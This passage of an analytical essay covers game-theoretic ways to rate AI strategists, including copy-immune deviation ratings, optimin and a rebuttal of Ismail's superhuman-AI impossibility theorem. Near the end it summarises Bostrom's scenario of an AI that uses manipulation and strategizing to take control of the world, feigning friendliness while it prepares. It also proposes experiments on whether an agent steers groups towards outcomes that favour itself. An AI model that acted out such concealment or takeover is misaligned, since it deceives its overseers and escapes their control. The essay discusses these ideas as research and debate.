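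rating of a = sum over the others' actions b of G(a, b) × σ(b | a).

G is the player's payoff, and σ is the joint distribution that everyone is assumed to follow. If a strategy has zero probability under σ, its rating is undefined, and one suggested fix is to rate it at its lowest possible payoff. In the A and B example, this gives the following ratings.

| Assumed play | Rating of A | Rating of B |
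|---|---|---|
| Both follow A | 3 | 0 |
| Both follow B | 0 | 2 |
| Each independently follows A with probability 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Both follow A 40% of the time and both follow B 60% of the time | 3 | 2 |

The first three rows are the game's Nash equilibria. The fourth is a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal coordinates the players. So A can rank above B, below it or level with it, depending on the choice of σ. Marris and colleagues acknowledge this, and their algorithm takes the type of equilibrium and the selection rule as inputs. They recommend coarse correlated equilibria in which deviating reduces a player's payoff as much as possible, and they use entropy to choose among those that remain. For this game, this gives the fourth row.

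A selection rule can also bring back the problem with copies. One rule, which selects the limiting logit equilibrium, follows a path that begins with all players choosing at random and gradually makes them more responsive to payoffs. With one strategy of each kind, the path begins at an even split, where A pays 1.5 and B pays 1, and leads to A. With two more copies of B, random choice picks B three times in four. B then pays 1.5 and A pays 0.75, so the path leads to B, and the copies reverse the chosen equilibrium as they reversed the average.

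Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, identified this flaw and replaced the usual entropy with a measure that counts copies as one strategy. They then rated 17 language models on 500 prompts as a three-player game in which one player picks a prompt and the other two pick models that compete to answer it. When they added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly, its Elo rank fell sharply, but it stayed first in their equilibrium ratings even with 500 such prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, so its first place is not good evidence of quality, but that doesn't undermine the test of immunity to copies.

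In the same data, the ranking also depends on the type of equilibrium. Three models tied for first under a coarse correlated equilibrium, whereas a Nash equilibrium separated them. Liu and colleagues compared their Nash equilibrium with others of the same game, 128 in all, and defend it as the risk-dominant one. Risk dominance is a reasonable criterion, but it is one of the contested rules that the ratings were supposed to avoid.

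### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, introduced the first rating that is immune to copies in games with any number of players and any payoffs. It doesn't require a unique equilibrium. Instead, it looks at how much a player would gain by ignoring the shared signal and committing to one strategy. For player p and strategy a′, this deviation gain is

δₚ(a′) = sum over joint actions a of σ(a) × [Gₚ(a′, others' actions in a) − Gₚ(a)].

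A joint distribution σ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no deviation gain is positive. *Correlated optimin* (2026) contrasts this with a correlated equilibrium, where players may deviate after seeing their recommended actions.

Many distributions usually qualify, and the method picks those that make deviating most costly. It solves a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

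minimise t, subject to δₚ(a′) ≤ t for every player p and strategy a′,

where the variables are t and the probabilities in σ. The strategies that hold t up, because their gains cannot all go lower, receive t as their rating. The program fixes those gains and repeats the calculation for the remaining strategies until all of them have a rating. Each round settles at least one strategy, and computers solve linear programmes efficiently. Ratings are never positive, and a rating of 0 means that a player would lose nothing by committing to that strategy.

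In the A and B game, let both players follow A with probability x and B otherwise. A player who commits to A loses 2 points whenever both would have followed B, so the expected gain is −2(1 − x). A player who commits to B loses 3 points whenever both would have followed A, so the expected gain is −3x. The larger of these gains is lowest when they are equal, at x = 0.4, so A and B both get −1.2. Under the same distribution, A has the higher payoff rating.

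Adding copies of a strategy doesn't change the result, because the method depends only on the set of achievable deviation gains. A copy of B adds a constraint identical to B's own, which has no effect. It also adds new joint actions, but each has the same effect on every deviation gain as an existing one, so the set of achievable gains stays the same. With three copies of B, every strategy still gets −1.2.

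The 2025 paper proves three other useful properties of the ratings. In two-player zero-sum games, they match Nash averages up to a constant. They don't change if a player receives a bonus that depends only on what others do, like the sponsor's bonus that reversed payoff dominance in the stag hunt. And a strategy that is at least as good as another against everything never gets a lower rating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this last property puts defecting first, with a rating of 0 against −1 for cooperating, whereas Melting Pot's resident test ranked cooperating first.

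To rank language models, Marris and colleagues used August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. Each model player's payoff is their model's score on the task minus the other model's, and the task player's payoff is the size of the difference. This rewards choosing tasks that separate good models, whereas in Nash averaging the task player looks for tasks on which they all do badly. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first, each because of different tasks. Claude was strong at generating code, for example, and Gemini at summarising.

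A four-way tie fairly describes models with different strengths. But the two model players are in pure conflict, and only the task player makes the game general-sum, so the application provides little evidence about rating partners. In a small simulation that comes closer, the researchers started with eight random policies per player, repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones, and measured how far the population was from an equilibrium of the full game. In Sheriff, a negotiation game, selection by deviation rating reduced that distance and selection by average payoff did not. The players' average payoffs changed about equally under both methods, so getting closer to equilibrium did not make the players better off.

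### Which choices remain

Deviation ratings settle one part of the selection problem, because everyone who applies them to the same table of payoffs gets the same numbers. But they do this by choosing the equilibrium that players lose the most by leaving, which is itself a selection rule. Marris and colleagues call the rule natural because strict equilibria tend to have high payoffs, but the A and B game shows how far this tendency can fail. If matching on A gives a payoff of 100 and matching on B gives 1, the calculation puts both players on B about 99% of the time, because B needs that much weight before players lose as much by leaving it as by leaving A. A and B then both get a rating of −0.99.

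The distributions behind these ratings also require coordination that strangers lack. Two players need to see the same signal to play A together 40% of the time and B together the rest of the time. In the battle of the sexes, where each partner gets 2 if they attend his or her favourite event together and 1 if they attend the other's, the strictest equilibrium has both partners going to the opera half the time and to the football the other half. The opera lover's ratings are −0.5 for the opera and −1 for the football, and the football lover's are the reverse. If each picks the higher-rated strategy, they go to different events and both get 0.

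Ignoring copies of a strategy is useful when rating models on a public leaderboard, where, as *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) notes, developers can easily release many near-identical versions of a model. It is a defect on a road where 99 drivers keep left and one keeps right. A rating that ignores copies counts the 99 drivers as one strategy and ranks left and right equally, so a newcomer who relied on it could choose right and collide with almost every other driver. The payoff table cannot show whether repeated entries are redundant or reflect whom a player will meet. These ratings also cannot account for a strategy that nobody put in the table, such as the exploiter in Welfare Diplomacy.

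So these methods mostly move the selection problem into the type of equilibrium, the rule for choosing one, and the list of strategies. Newer work often avoids the problem by studying only zero-sum games. *Nash without Numbers* (2026), for instance, rates Atari agents in a game against an opponent who picks the tasks. An evaluator who knows how common each kind of partner is can weight a player's scores by those frequencies, and the average is then a sound measure of how well the player will do. Without that knowledge, a table of how each player does with each kind of partner is more useful than a rank, because a reader who later learns the frequencies can still apply them.

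## Whether "superhuman strategist" can be defined

Calling a machine a superhuman strategist ranks it above people, and the ranking depends on the standard used. The machine might earn more than its human opponents, or it might earn more than people do against the same players. In two-player zero-sum games, these standards mostly agree. A chess program that beats every person, for example, meets both. When players' interests partly align, a machine can meet one standard and fail the other.

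### Earning more than the other player

One possible definition of a superhuman strategist is a player who never earns less than its opponent. In the stag hunt, a hunter can guarantee this by hunting hare, but two hunters who both hunt hare get 3 each, when they would get 4 each by hunting stag.

Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, call a strategy insuperable if no reply to it gives the other player a higher payoff than its user gets. They prove that in any two-player game with finitely many actions, at least one player has such a strategy, though it may involve randomising. Their proof uses a result about linear inequalities, but von Neumann's minimax theorem leads to the same conclusion. Imagine a second game in which the first player's score is the difference between the original payoffs,

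d(x, y) = u₁(x, y) − u₂(x, y),

and the second player's score is the negative of that. This new game is zero-sum, so it has a value. If the value is 0 or more, the first player can guarantee earning at least as much as the second on average. If it is 0 or less, the second player can do the same. In a symmetric game, where the players could swap places without changing anything, the value is 0 and both have an insuperable strategy.

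This standard is therefore easy to meet, but meeting it is often not worthwhile. In the battle of the sexes, the opera lover's only insuperable strategy is to go to the opera, and the football lover's is to go to the football. If both follow these strategies, each gets 0 and neither loses to the other. In the driving game, the two players' payoffs are always equal, so every policy is insuperable, including one that always crashes. Chalub and Souza give an example in which never losing is plainly a mistake.

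| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| **Second** | 4, 5 | 8, 8 |

The second action earns more points whatever the other player does, and if both players use it, they get 8 points each. But only the first action is insuperable. A player who switches to it while the other keeps using the second gets 3 fewer points but finishes 1 point ahead of the other player.

Chalub and Souza study evolution, where relative success can matter more than absolute success. If two animals compete for one place, the one with the higher payoff takes it, however low both payoffs are. In a larger population, an animal that harms itself to harm one rival mostly helps the others. Chalub and Souza simulated animals that either give way or fight over a resource worth 3, where a fight does 10 units of harm. In populations of up to 13, but not in larger ones, a lone fighter was more likely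 to take over than if every animal had an equal chance. If a strategist cares about finishing ahead, its payoffs should include that preference from the start.

Repetition makes it easier to do well without losing. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) applies a similar idea to repeated games and notes that some unbeatable strategies also achieve mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, is nearly unbeatable in the prisoner's dilemma. It can fall at most 5 points behind, which doesn't affect the average over an endless game, and two players who use it always cooperate. But tit-for-tat never finishes ahead of anyone, so a definition that requires winning would exclude it.

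### Guaranteeing a good result

A superhuman strategist might instead be one that can guarantee itself a higher expected payoff than people can. In the driving game, the highest such guarantee is −4.5, which anyone can get by flipping a coin to choose a side, while ordinary drivers earn 1 by following the local convention. Even in zero-sum games, the payoff a player can guarantee may be much worse than its results against actual opponents. DORA beat leading players at two-player Diplomacy but lost about nine games in ten to an agent trained to exploit it.

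In *One for all, all for one* (2019), the economist Mehmet Ismail proposes a less pessimistic guarantee than the security level, one that excludes partners who hurt themselves in order to hurt the player. Players consider a non-binding agreement that specifies a strategy for each. A player's worst case is the lowest payoff he could get by keeping the agreement if the other either keeps it too or makes a switch that raises the other's own payoff. An agreement is an "optimin" if no alternative improves one player's worst case without making another's worse. In Ismail's example, both players have the same three actions and the game is symmetric, so the table gives only the row player's payoffs.

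| | Other plays first | Other plays second | Other plays third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Second** | 105 | 95 | 0 |
| **Third** | 0 | 210 | 5 |

Suppose both players agree on the first action. Either could gain 5 by switching to the second, but the one who kept the agreement would still get 100. Switching to the third would leave the other player with nothing, but Ismail does not count it because whoever switched would also get nothing. Each player's worst case is therefore 100, and no other agreement without randomisation offers as much. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose the third action, which gives each player 5.

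Ismail (2023), in *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, turns this into a standard for AI systems. Players achieve super-Nash performance if each is guaranteed at least a Nash equilibrium payoff, even when others make profitable switches. He proves that for every Nash equilibrium, some optimin meets this standard. Nobody can profit by leaving an equilibrium, so each player's worst case there is the equilibrium payoff. If no agreement improves on these worst cases, the equilibrium is itself an optimin. Otherwise, some optimin is at least as good for everyone.

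Two programs that always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma fail this test, because a defector would leave its partner with 0. If the game lasts 100 rounds, two tit-for-tat players pass it comfortably. Either can gain by defecting in the last round, but by then the other has 297 points, compared with 100 for players who always defect. Other profitable departures do little more damage, because tit-for-tat never falls more than 5 points behind its partner. If the partner earns more than the agreed 300, tit-for-tat still earns more than 295.

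Optimin also fits how people play some games better than Nash equilibrium does. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, each player gets that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number n gets n + 2 and the other gets n − 2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, but people in experiments tend towards 100. If the players agree on 100, either can gain only by switching to 99, which still leaves the other with 97. If the bonus and penalty are raised far enough above 2, the optimin drops to the lowest number, and people's choices move towards it too.

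Optimin does not solve the selection problem, although Ismail told King's College London, in *New research could reshape our understanding of AI* (2025), that it is as significant an improvement over Nash equilibrium as Nash equilibrium was over earlier concepts. Keeping left and keeping right are both optimins in the driving game, and so are both evenings out in the battle of the sexes. Optimin's guarantee also depends on the partner starting from the same agreement. In Ismail's example, a partner who expects the Nash equilibrium plays the third action, and a player who keeps to the first gets 0. Because optimin applies to a combination of strategies, it cannot be used to judge which of two players is the better strategist.

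### Populations, adaptation and joint results

A claim about a named population can be much more precise. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that plays an online game of territorial conquest. The agent won 946 of 1,147 games, including 69.6% of those against people rated 100 or above. It came first in all ten weekly standings while it played, and did significantly better than each of the two strongest humans. The paper calls the agent superhuman in the sense that it achieved these results. Diplodocus's results support a similar claim about the players in one tournament, and Cicero's support one about the players in one league.

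A claim that a player is superhuman may not carry over to other populations when conventions matter. A driver who has learned to keep left does perfectly in Britain but crashes in France. Measuring how quickly a player adapts to new partners does not fully solve this problem, because adapting faster is not always better. If one driver keeps left, the other keeps right, and each switches to the side the other used last time, they will crash again, and keep crashing as long as both react this quickly. They would coordinate if one of them reacted more slowly. Adapting quickly also cannot undo a wrong first move against an opponent who never forgives one.

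Judging players by the joint result has a different weakness, because a player can improve that result by being generous rather than skilful. Against a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always cooperates raises the total from 2 to 5 but gets nothing. In the battle of the sexes, a player who always gives way produces the highest total with a stubborn partner, but two such players end up at different events. In Diplomacy with a fixed prize, the total is the same whoever wins, so it cannot be used to rank players. Players may also disagree about which joint result is best, just as Nash's rule and its rivals give different divisions of a dollar. Good joint results may still be exactly what people want from a machine.

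### Ismail's impossibility theorem

A more demanding definition combines several of these standards, and Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, argues that under certain conditions no machine can meet it. He considers two-player games in which the players take turns and see every move. A human and a machine play each game in both roles, and one outperforms the other by earning more in total. A superhuman machine must outperform the human in at least one game and never be outperformed in any. Its strategy must also never be below average for people, in the judgement of experts. Ismail makes three assumptions about the human:

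- Access: the human can read the machine's source code and so knows its strategy.
- Rationality: the human chooses whatever earns the most against that strategy.
- Freedom of the Mind: the machine cannot copy the human's brain to predict what the human will do.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total payoff grows with each turn, but a player who continues gets less than they would have by stopping if the other player stops next. With six turns, the payoffs are as follows.

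| Play stops on | Who moves | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | First | 2 | 1 |
| Turn 2 | Second | 1 | 4 |
| Turn 3 | First | 4 | 3 |
| Turn 4 | Second | 3 | 6 |
| Turn 5 | First | 6 | 5 |
| Turn 6 | Second | 5 | 8 |
| Never | – | 8 | 7 |

On turn 6, the second player gets 8 by stopping and 7 by continuing, so they should stop. The first player can foresee this, so they should stop on turn 5 to get 6 instead of 5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so if both players respond optimally at every point, the game ends on turn 1. In experiments, most people continue at their first opportunity.

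Ismail's argument has six steps:

1. Suppose that a superhuman machine exists. If its solution has both players respond optimally at every turn, play stops on turn 1. The machine then earns less than people usually do, so it is not superhuman.
2. The machine also earns too little if it moves first and stops at once with probability above 0.75. With m turns, it gets less than 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (m + 2), which is below the human average in a long game.
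3. The machine must therefore continue on turn 1 at least a quarter of the time.
4. The human reads the machine's strategy and plays a best response to it.
5. The machine cannot predict the human, so its own strategy is not a best response to the human's.
6. The player who best-responds earns more in both roles. The human therefore outperforms the machine, which contradicts the assumption that it is superhuman.

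*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (Ismail, 2023) revises the assumptions. It replaces Freedom of the Mind with Strategic Unpredictability, the assumption that the human is free to depart from whatever the machine predicts. It also replaces the experts' judgement with experimental averages, so the machine must now be able to earn at least the average human payoff against some human strategy.

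To estimate that average, Ismail uses a review of centipede experiments by Krockow, Colman and Pulford. In games of this kind, the earliest average stopping point was 40% of the way through. He concludes that people average more than 0.8m − 0.5, but this bound is about twice what it should be. If play stops on turn j, the two payoffs average j + 0.5, so stopping 40% of the way through gives 0.4m + 0.5. The error matters little, because the second step still works in a game with twelve turns.

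Ismail also argues that any three of the four assumptions are compatible. In practice, according to King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), a machine may outperform people in every game if they cannot work out their best action, cannot see or understand the machine's strategy, or are predictable.

### A best response that finishes behind

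The sixth step of the proof is wrong. Suppose a machine always continues in the six-turn game, except on its own last turn, where it continues with probability 0.4. If the human moves first and reaches turn 5, stopping gives the human 6, while continuing gives an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2, so the human continues. If the human moves second, stopping on turn 4 gives 6, while continuing on turn 4 and stopping on turn 6 again gives an average of 6.2.

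| The human moves | Human's average payoff | Machine's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Second | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Total | 12.4 | 13.2 |

The human knows the machine's strategy, plays the best response to it, and still earns less. The machine makes continuing just attractive enough that a rational partner will do it, much as Gilboa and Samet's simple machines take advantage of a stronger player. The machine also averages 6.6 per game, which people would match only if their games usually reached the sixth turn or later.

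The fifth step has a related problem. The machine can predict what the human will do here without copying the human's brain. Given that the human can read its strategy and wants the highest payoff, the machine can do the same calculation as the human. A rational human will make the choice this calculation predicts, despite being free to make another.

The revised paper avoids this counterexample by redefining "outperforms". A player now outperforms another if it has some strategy that would earn it more than the other player gets, whether or not that strategy is the best response. Against this machine, the human can stop at the first opportunity in both roles, which gives the human 2 + 4 = 6 in total and the machine 1 + 1 = 2. The human therefore outperforms the machine by this definition, but only by giving up more than half of the 12.4 points that a best response would earn.

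The same strategy works against any machine that continues on turn 1 with some probability c greater than 0. A human who stops as soon as possible finishes 1 point ahead when moving first. When moving second, the human leads by 3 if the machine continued and trails by 1 if it stopped, an average lead of 4c − 1. The total lead across both games is therefore 4c on average, which is positive. The human does not have to work out the machine's strategy, be unpredictable or maximise anything.

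The conclusion of the revised theorem holds, but the assumptions about the human are unnecessary because the definition of a superhuman machine is already contradictory. It requires a player who never loses and also does as well as people do. To earn what people earn, a player must sometimes continue, and a player who continues can finish behind one who stops. The stag hunt has the same conflict, because averaging more than 3 requires hunting stag, and a stag hunter can lose to a hare hunter.

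### Would a human champion pass?

The revised argument applies equally to people. Anyone who continues in the centipede game could finish behind an opponent who stops at once, so no human can be a champion by this definition. Even in chess, if a program can make a losing mistake in some position that an opponent can reach, then some sequence of moves beats it, and the program counts as outperformed even if nobody ever finds those moves.

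The original version depends more on what each side knows. Suppose a challenger could read a human chess champion's complete strategy and had unlimited time to find the best reply, while the champion could not change strategy in response. Over two games with colours swapped, the challenger would at least break even and beat any champion whose mistakes could be exploited. This would not show that the challenger was the better player. DORA lost to its exploiter under similar conditions.

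When interests partly align, a readable strategy can instead be an advantage. In the game of chicken, a machine benefits from visibly committing to drive straight, because a rational human will then swerve. Reading the strategy helps the human respond, but it also lets the machine influence that response.

Ismail recommends controlling access to data that could make people predictable, and giving selected researchers and policymakers access to advanced machines' strategies. The theorem does not support either policy, though there may be other good reasons for both. In the original version, a human who is unpredictable and knows the machine's strategy can still earn less, and in the revised version neither advantage matters.

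### The case for a general skill

A player can be better than people against most opponents without being the best against every opponent. Suppose, as before, that matching on convention A has a payoff of 3 and matching on B has a payoff of 2. Suppose also that 90% of people follow A in some towns, and 90% follow B in others.

| Player | Average in an A town | Average in a B town |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows A | 2.7 | 0.3 |
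| Always follows B | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Learns the local convention first | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The player who learns the local convention does at least as well as the others in both kinds of town. That player therefore ranks first whatever the mix of towns, so an evaluator need not decide how to weight them. A machine that understood people better than other people do could rank first in the same way across a wide range of populations. Opponents built to defeat it would be exceptions, but people rarely meet such opponents either.

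A skilled player may also be able to change the equilibrium. In the stag hunt experiments in Manchester, simple announcements usually brought pairs to the better equilibrium when nobody had a reason to lie. A strategist who knew which promises people would believe, and whom to persuade first, might move a whole group from hare to stag, or equally to an equilibrium that mainly benefits the strategist.

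The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes much further in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, he lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. They include hacking, social manipulation and strategizing, which is the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. An AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

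This definition avoids averaging over possible partners because it compares the AI with everyone else at once. It suits a struggle for control, where the AI has to achieve its goal despite resistance. It is less useful for judging how well an AI would bargain or cooperate with people who are not trying to stop it. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI pretends to be friendly while it prepares, so its success depends partly on others not recognising how capable it is.

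The same summary quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether the first gap might be more like the one between an elephant and a mouse.

### The case that the population comes first

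How well a player does also depends on who others think it is. Suppose people hunt stag 80% of the time with another person, but only 70% of the time with a machine they believe can outthink them. A person who hunts stag then averages 3.2. A machine that knows only these overall rates would average 2.8 by hunting stag, so its best choice is to hunt hare for 3. It earns less than an ordinary person because people trust it less. To do better, it would have to predict which partners will hunt stag.

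The Diplomacy results leave open the possibility that "superhuman strategist" means little until we specify the other players and what they know about the machine. Diplodocus and Cicero did well when their opponents did not know which player was the machine. People who knew that a computer was playing reported lying to Cicero more than to one another. In a game with several players, the others also have a reason to team up against a known champion.

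The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman raise a different doubt about Bostrom's strategist. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they accept that AI may far surpass people in many technical and creative fields. But they expect its advantage to be much smaller in long-term strategy, because a world with many interacting people is too chaotic to predict far ahead. Similarly, complex weather models do much better than simple rules over a few days, but their advantage fades over longer periods.

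Barak and Edelman also think the usual comparison is wrong, since an AI with long-term plans would face people who have powerful AI tools of their own. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with one run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers could check whether this was working. An AI chief executive's plan might have no short explanation and might pay off only if the company followed it to the end. They see little evidence that such plans would work better in an unpredictable world.

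To support this, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors scored about 1.2. If information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

This is weak evidence about machines, because it reflects whom companies choose from the human range and is little guide to what much greater ability could achieve. The same data show chief executives' scores rising with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest, which suggests that the ability is of some use. A commenter on the essay adds that an AI would need to find only one long-term strategy that works. The argument from unpredictability is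 stronger. Unpredictability limits how far ahead a strategist can plan, but a strategist who keeps revising a plan may not need to see very far.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Records from a single tournament or league fit both views. A better test would put the same agent into several populations with different conventions, such as Hanabi players who learned online and families who learned at home, and compare it with skilled people who are also new to each group. If strategic skill is general, the agent should do better than these people in almost every group. If success depends mainly on the population, their ranking should change from group to group.

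Researchers could also tell partners, at random, that the agent is a person, a machine, or a machine with a long winning record, and have the same partners play it repeatedly for months. An advantage that lasted would be hard to attribute to anonymity. If the advantage shrank, the researchers would need to find out whether people had learned the agent's weaknesses or refused to cooperate with it.

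A separate experiment should test how well the agent can change which equilibrium a group plays. Groups could start in the worse equilibrium of a game like the stag hunt, and either the agent or a skilled person would try to move them to the better one. The agent and the person should have the same money and the same ways to communicate. A second game, with several good equilibria, would show whether the agent steers groups towards the one that pays it most.

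Barak and Edelman's claim could be tested by having human managers with AI advisers run simulated companies against an autonomous AI, in contests lasting from a few simulated weeks to many years. If they are right, the AI's advantage should level off or shrink as the contests get longer, whereas an AI with Bostrom's strategizing superpower should benefit from more time to plan. The customers and rivals would have to include real people, because simulated ones that the AI could learn to predict would remove the uncertainty on which Barak and Edelman's argument depends.
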